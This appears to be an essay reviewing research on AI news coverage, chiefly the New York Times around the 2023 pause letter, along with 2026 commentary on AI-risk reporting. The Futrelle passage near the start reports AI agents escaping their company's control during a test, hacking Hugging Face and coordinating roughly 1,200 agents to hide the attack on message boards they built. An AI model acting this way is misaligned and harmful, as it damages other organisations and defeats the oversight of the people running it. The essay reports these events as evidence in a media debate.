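In September 2026 the heads of AI companies began asking for a slowdown themselves. *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI* (Detrow and Kurtzleben, 2026) reported this on 14 September, after several companies had disclosed security incidents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade.

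Karl Bode, a journalist who writes about technology and the media, argues in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that the industry persuaded the press to "hyperventilate" over claims with no evidence behind them. He thinks talk of doom makes products sound more powerful than they are, helps companies get laws that protect them, and draws attention away from pollution, lost work and weak regulators. Myers West also called such talk a distraction in 2023, but Bode criticizes journalists as well as the industry.

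Bode says the Times presented Coxon to listeners as a whistleblower engaged in a "rebellion" that would "change everything". He objects that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, but leaves out Coxon's earlier job at OpenAI, which David Futrelle mentions in The Nation.

Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, thinks the warnings should be believed, and he cites evidence beyond Coxon's word. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators later described about 1,200 agents coordinating the attack and trying to cover it up on message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their own agents.

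Bode is right that none of this proves AI will kill everyone. But his claim that the story had only "the flimsiest tether to material reality" is hard to accept given a 91-page report on an actual attack. The hacks are also hard to classify in the long-running debate over near-term and distant risks, because they harmed companies in 2026 and are also evidence about whether people can keep control of more capable systems.

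Bode criticizes the Times for its treatment of Coxon in 2026, and Futrelle argues about the technology rather than the paper's reporting. Fortune (2026) looks back to Hinton's resignation in 2023 rather than the pause letter. It describes AI then as "mostly a story of astonishment" and says extinction was still largely absent from debate in the US Senate. The Senate claim is about politicians rather than the Times, which had put the "risk of extinction" in a headline in May 2023.

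## What studies of newspaper coverage measured

Several teams have done content analyses of AI coverage for periods before, during and after March 2023, and some included The New York Times. In a content analysis, researchers define a sample of articles in advance, code each one by fixed rules and count the results. Critics of AI coverage, by contrast, usually argue from examples, and sensational headlines are easy to find. None of the teams set out to study the pause letter, so their results are only indirect evidence of how it was covered.

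### The year before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen studied 208 articles published online between July 2021 and June 2022 by the Times (60 articles), The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The period ended five months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and nine months before the letter. Each article had AI as a main subject and discussed it in the headline or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 variables and generally agreed with one another in a test on part of the sample.

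The researchers recorded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or on its costs, meaning any risk, difficulty or drawback. The Times was close to even, with costs dominating in 26 articles (43.3 per cent) and benefits in 23 (38.3 per cent). The Post was more critical, with costs dominating in 50 per cent of articles and benefits in 29 per cent. The Journal was much more favourable, with costs dominating in 27 per cent and benefits in 58 per cent.

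"Costs" is a broad category, in which an article about a chatbot's inability to do arithmetic would count the same as one warning that it might end civilisation. In 2021 and 2022 the complaints were mostly modest. Just over half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, which the Times brought up more often than the other two papers did. About a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and about a tenth mentioned fake news. Only five mentioned the possibility of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. One Times article called IBM's Watson "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris".

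The Times was therefore already sceptical about AI before FLI published its letter. But it had usually complained that AI fell short of what was promised, whereas FLI feared that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to control. A story about machines replacing humanity would have been unusual in the Times in early 2022. Vicsek and colleagues suspect that newspapers gave more space to catastrophe after ChatGPT arrived, but their sample ends too early to test this.

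### Changes in tone

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen compared coverage of AI in the Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the letter. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability" in all three. Journalists wrote as if AI was bound to change society but left open how.

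Magalhães and Smit think "hype" is too simple a word for the coverage. They found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also a lot of uncertainty about where AI was heading. They also found continuing power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens, which made AI a political subject as well as a technical one. They call the result a "mediated technological drama", in which journalists both take part and tell the story. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

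Magalhães said the research "doesn't exactly let journalists off the hook". In his view, presenting AI as inevitable served big technology companies, and newspapers should have given more space to people who had long called for "radical resistance" to how companies were developing it.

The pause letter does not fit this account well, because newspapers that covered it were also reporting the idea that AI's advance was a choice. On Hard Fork, Pichai came much closer to describing that advance as inevitable. Gebru and her co-authors had made nearly the same complaint about FLI that Magalhães makes about newspapers.

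The University of Manchester study reports themes for three newspapers and 40 months combined, without counts, so it does not show whether the Times described AI as inevitable more often in April 2023 than in 2021. Some of the comparisons with nuclear weapons may have come from people the journalists quoted, such as the signers of the extinction statement.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) give counts in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, based on 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They used a program to label the "semantic frames" in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is a template for a type of situation, with slots for the people and things involved, and is a narrower concept than framing in media research. The "Warning" frame, for instance, has slots for a speaker and a topic.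 If a journalist asks why artists are warning against AI-generated images, the word "warning" triggers the frame, the artists fill the speaker slot and the images are part of the topic.

The program found 37 Warning frames before the launch and 845 after it. Most of that increase came from growth in coverage, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. Warning frames also tripled as a share of all frames, from about 0.8 in every thousand to 2.3, but remained rare.

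Two annotators also read 400 sentences containing language about danger, half of them from before the launch. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9 per cent, although an article can discuss extinction without using the term.

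None of this describes the Times, because Ryazanov and colleagues removed sites that required a subscription, including the Times and the Post, from their list of the most visited English-language news sites. The 18 that remained included CNN, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The New York Times appears only where other outlets repeated its reporting, such as its report that Pichai had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Journalists also use "warn" to report other people's alarm, so the count of the word could have risen simply because more people were issuing warnings. Hundreds of people did so in the extinction statement of 30 May, the day before the sample ends.

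In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) analysed 1,682 headlines about AI from ten American and European newspapers, including the Times, between June 2022 and May 2023. The Times ran almost 11 times as many of these headlines in the six months after ChatGPT's launch as in the six months before. For all ten papers together, the number rose about fivefold.

Sanguinetti and Palomo combined nine features of each headline into an index of "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is a kind of alien acting independently of people. A headline scores higher if it presents AI as the one doing something, uses a verb that normally describes a human action, or mentions dangers such as machines escaping control. Questions and words expressing uncertainty also raise the score, while names of people, places and organisations lower it.

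By this measure, the Times's headlines became slightly less anxious after ChatGPT's launch. The index fell by about 7 per cent across the five national newspapers, rising only at El País. The Times still had the third-highest score of the ten papers over the whole year. Across the five regional papers, the index rose by 61 per cent. It began to decline in both groups in March, which would be unexpected if GPT-4 and the pause letter had made headlines more anxious.

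Negative sentiment in the headlines of all ten papers rose by 59 per cent over the same period, so the drop in the index does not mean that the headlines became less alarmed. The Times's headline on the letter, with its "profound risks", would probably score well on several parts of the index, because it mentions Musk, contains no question and has people as its subject. The nine features are also rather loosely related to one another. Their reliability score was 0.587, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

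### Who got quoted

Weiss-Blatt wanted reporters to say more about the people behind the warnings. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people quoted and mentioned in a sample of the Times's AI articles from January to March 2024. People who worked in the commercial technology industry made up 67 per cent of those quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned. Only 3.5 per cent of those mentioned came from civil society organisations.

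These articles appeared about a year after the pause letter, so the figures can't be applied to the spring of 2023. The Times may have relied on the industry just as heavily then, or it may have turned to company sources more as AI became a bigger business story. Only two of the four people named in the opening that Newton quoted from the Times report on the letter came from the industry. Four names are far too few to compare with Barakat's percentages, but they illustrate a difficulty with sorting people by employer. Musk, who asked the industry to stop, and Altman, who declined to, would both count as industry voices.

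There is some evidence that the choice of sources affects coverage. In the 2021–22 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, benefits dominated in 71 per cent of those that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 per cent of those that cited no such person. Part of this gap must come from the subject, since stories about new products naturally quote their makers. Among articles that cited only invested people, costs dominated most often at the Times, in 38 per cent compared with 7 per cent at the Journal, because Times journalists supplied the criticism themselves. There were only 52 such articles across the three papers, so the percentages for single papers rest on small numbers.

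Barakat also found that the Times called industry figures "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". In another article it named the industry's experts but referred to their critics only as civil society groups and academics. Barakat thinks this makes outsiders look like contrarians whatever they say, and the contrast in wording supports her.

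Her complaint about vocabulary is weaker. The word "chatbot" appeared 180 times in her sample, while "large language models" and "natural language processing" appeared fewer than 20 times. She argues that obscure language helps companies keep their power. But most newspaper readers know what a chatbot is, and many would not understand "natural language processing".

### Separating the letter from ChatGPT and GPT-4

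The letter got a great deal of coverage, but journalists were already writing more about AI every month when it appeared. Columbia University's Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, tracked the increase using a database of online news and an archive of television broadcasts. It reported in CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* that online coverage of ChatGPT picked up in January and February 2023, around when BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine and Google announced its rival, Bard. Television stations also began running stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023.

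The Tow Center did not give separate numbers for the Times. Neither did Karanouh (2023), who collected 10,902 headlines about AI from 100 popular news sources, including the Times, for *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*. The monthly count rose from 748 in December to 2,716 in February. Karanouh stopped collecting on 29 March, the day the Times reported the letter, so the letter can't explain that rise.

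Those headlines also give an idea of what editors cared about just before the letter. In the 7,989 that Karanouh kept after removing duplicates and irrelevant items, "stock" appeared 396 times, "job" 172 times, "ethic" 52 times and "bias" 36 times. Some critics feared that extinction would push bias out of the news, but headlines rarely mentioned bias even before the letter.

In the ten newspapers that Sanguinetti and Palomo studied, the number of AI headlines grew every month, from 44 in November to 446 in May. The letter may have contributed to the growth in April and May, but the number had already been rising for four months before the letter appeared.

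Weekly figures are better for linking a rise in coverage to an event. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, sorted 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets by topic and looked for peaks. Stories about companies developing AI peaked in mid-February, after the Bard and Bing announcements. Stories about regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May. The researchers tentatively link this surge to a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May. Their examples do not include the letter.

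That is only weak evidence that the letter made little difference, because Xian and colleagues were illustrating a pattern and did not try to explain every rise. Even their May example has another possible explanation, since the Times had published its interview with Hinton on 1 May. The sample also includes only 128 Times articles, about half of one per cent of the total. Their university's subscription did not give them full access to the database of major American dailies.

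| Study | Period | Material from the Times | Can it detect a change in late March 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | 60 articles | No, it ends too early |
| University of Manchester | June 2020 to September 2023 | One of three newspapers | No, it gives themes for the whole period |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | None | No, it divides the year at ChatGPT's launch |
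| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 2022 to May 2023 | Headlines, as one of ten newspapers | Only by month, for groups of newspapers |
| Karanouh | November 2022 to 29 March 2023 | Headlines, as one of 100 sources | No, it ends that day |
| Xian and colleagues | January 2018 to November 2023 | 128 articles | By week, but for all outlets together |
| Barakat | January to March 2024 | The whole sample | No, it starts too late |
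| CJR | About six months from ChatGPT's launch | No separate figures | Only in online and television news as a whole |

Google opened Bard to some users a week after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, and the letter made the news eight days later, so a monthly total mixes coverage of all three. Comparing the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after is even cruder, because about four of the later months had passed before the letter appeared.

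Daily counts from the Times alone would help separate the letter's effect on coverage from GPT-4's, but not fully. The letter's main demand was a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so reporters covering the letter were also covering the model.

A researcher could learn more by collecting every Times article on AI from January to June 2023 and recording whether it mentions the letter, which dangers it describes and who raises them. If mentions of extinction became more common even in articles that don't mention the letter or its organisers, the cause was probably something broader, such as GPT-4 or Hinton's resignation. If they appeared mainly in articles that mention the letter, there would be stronger evidence that the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, changed what the Times wrote about.
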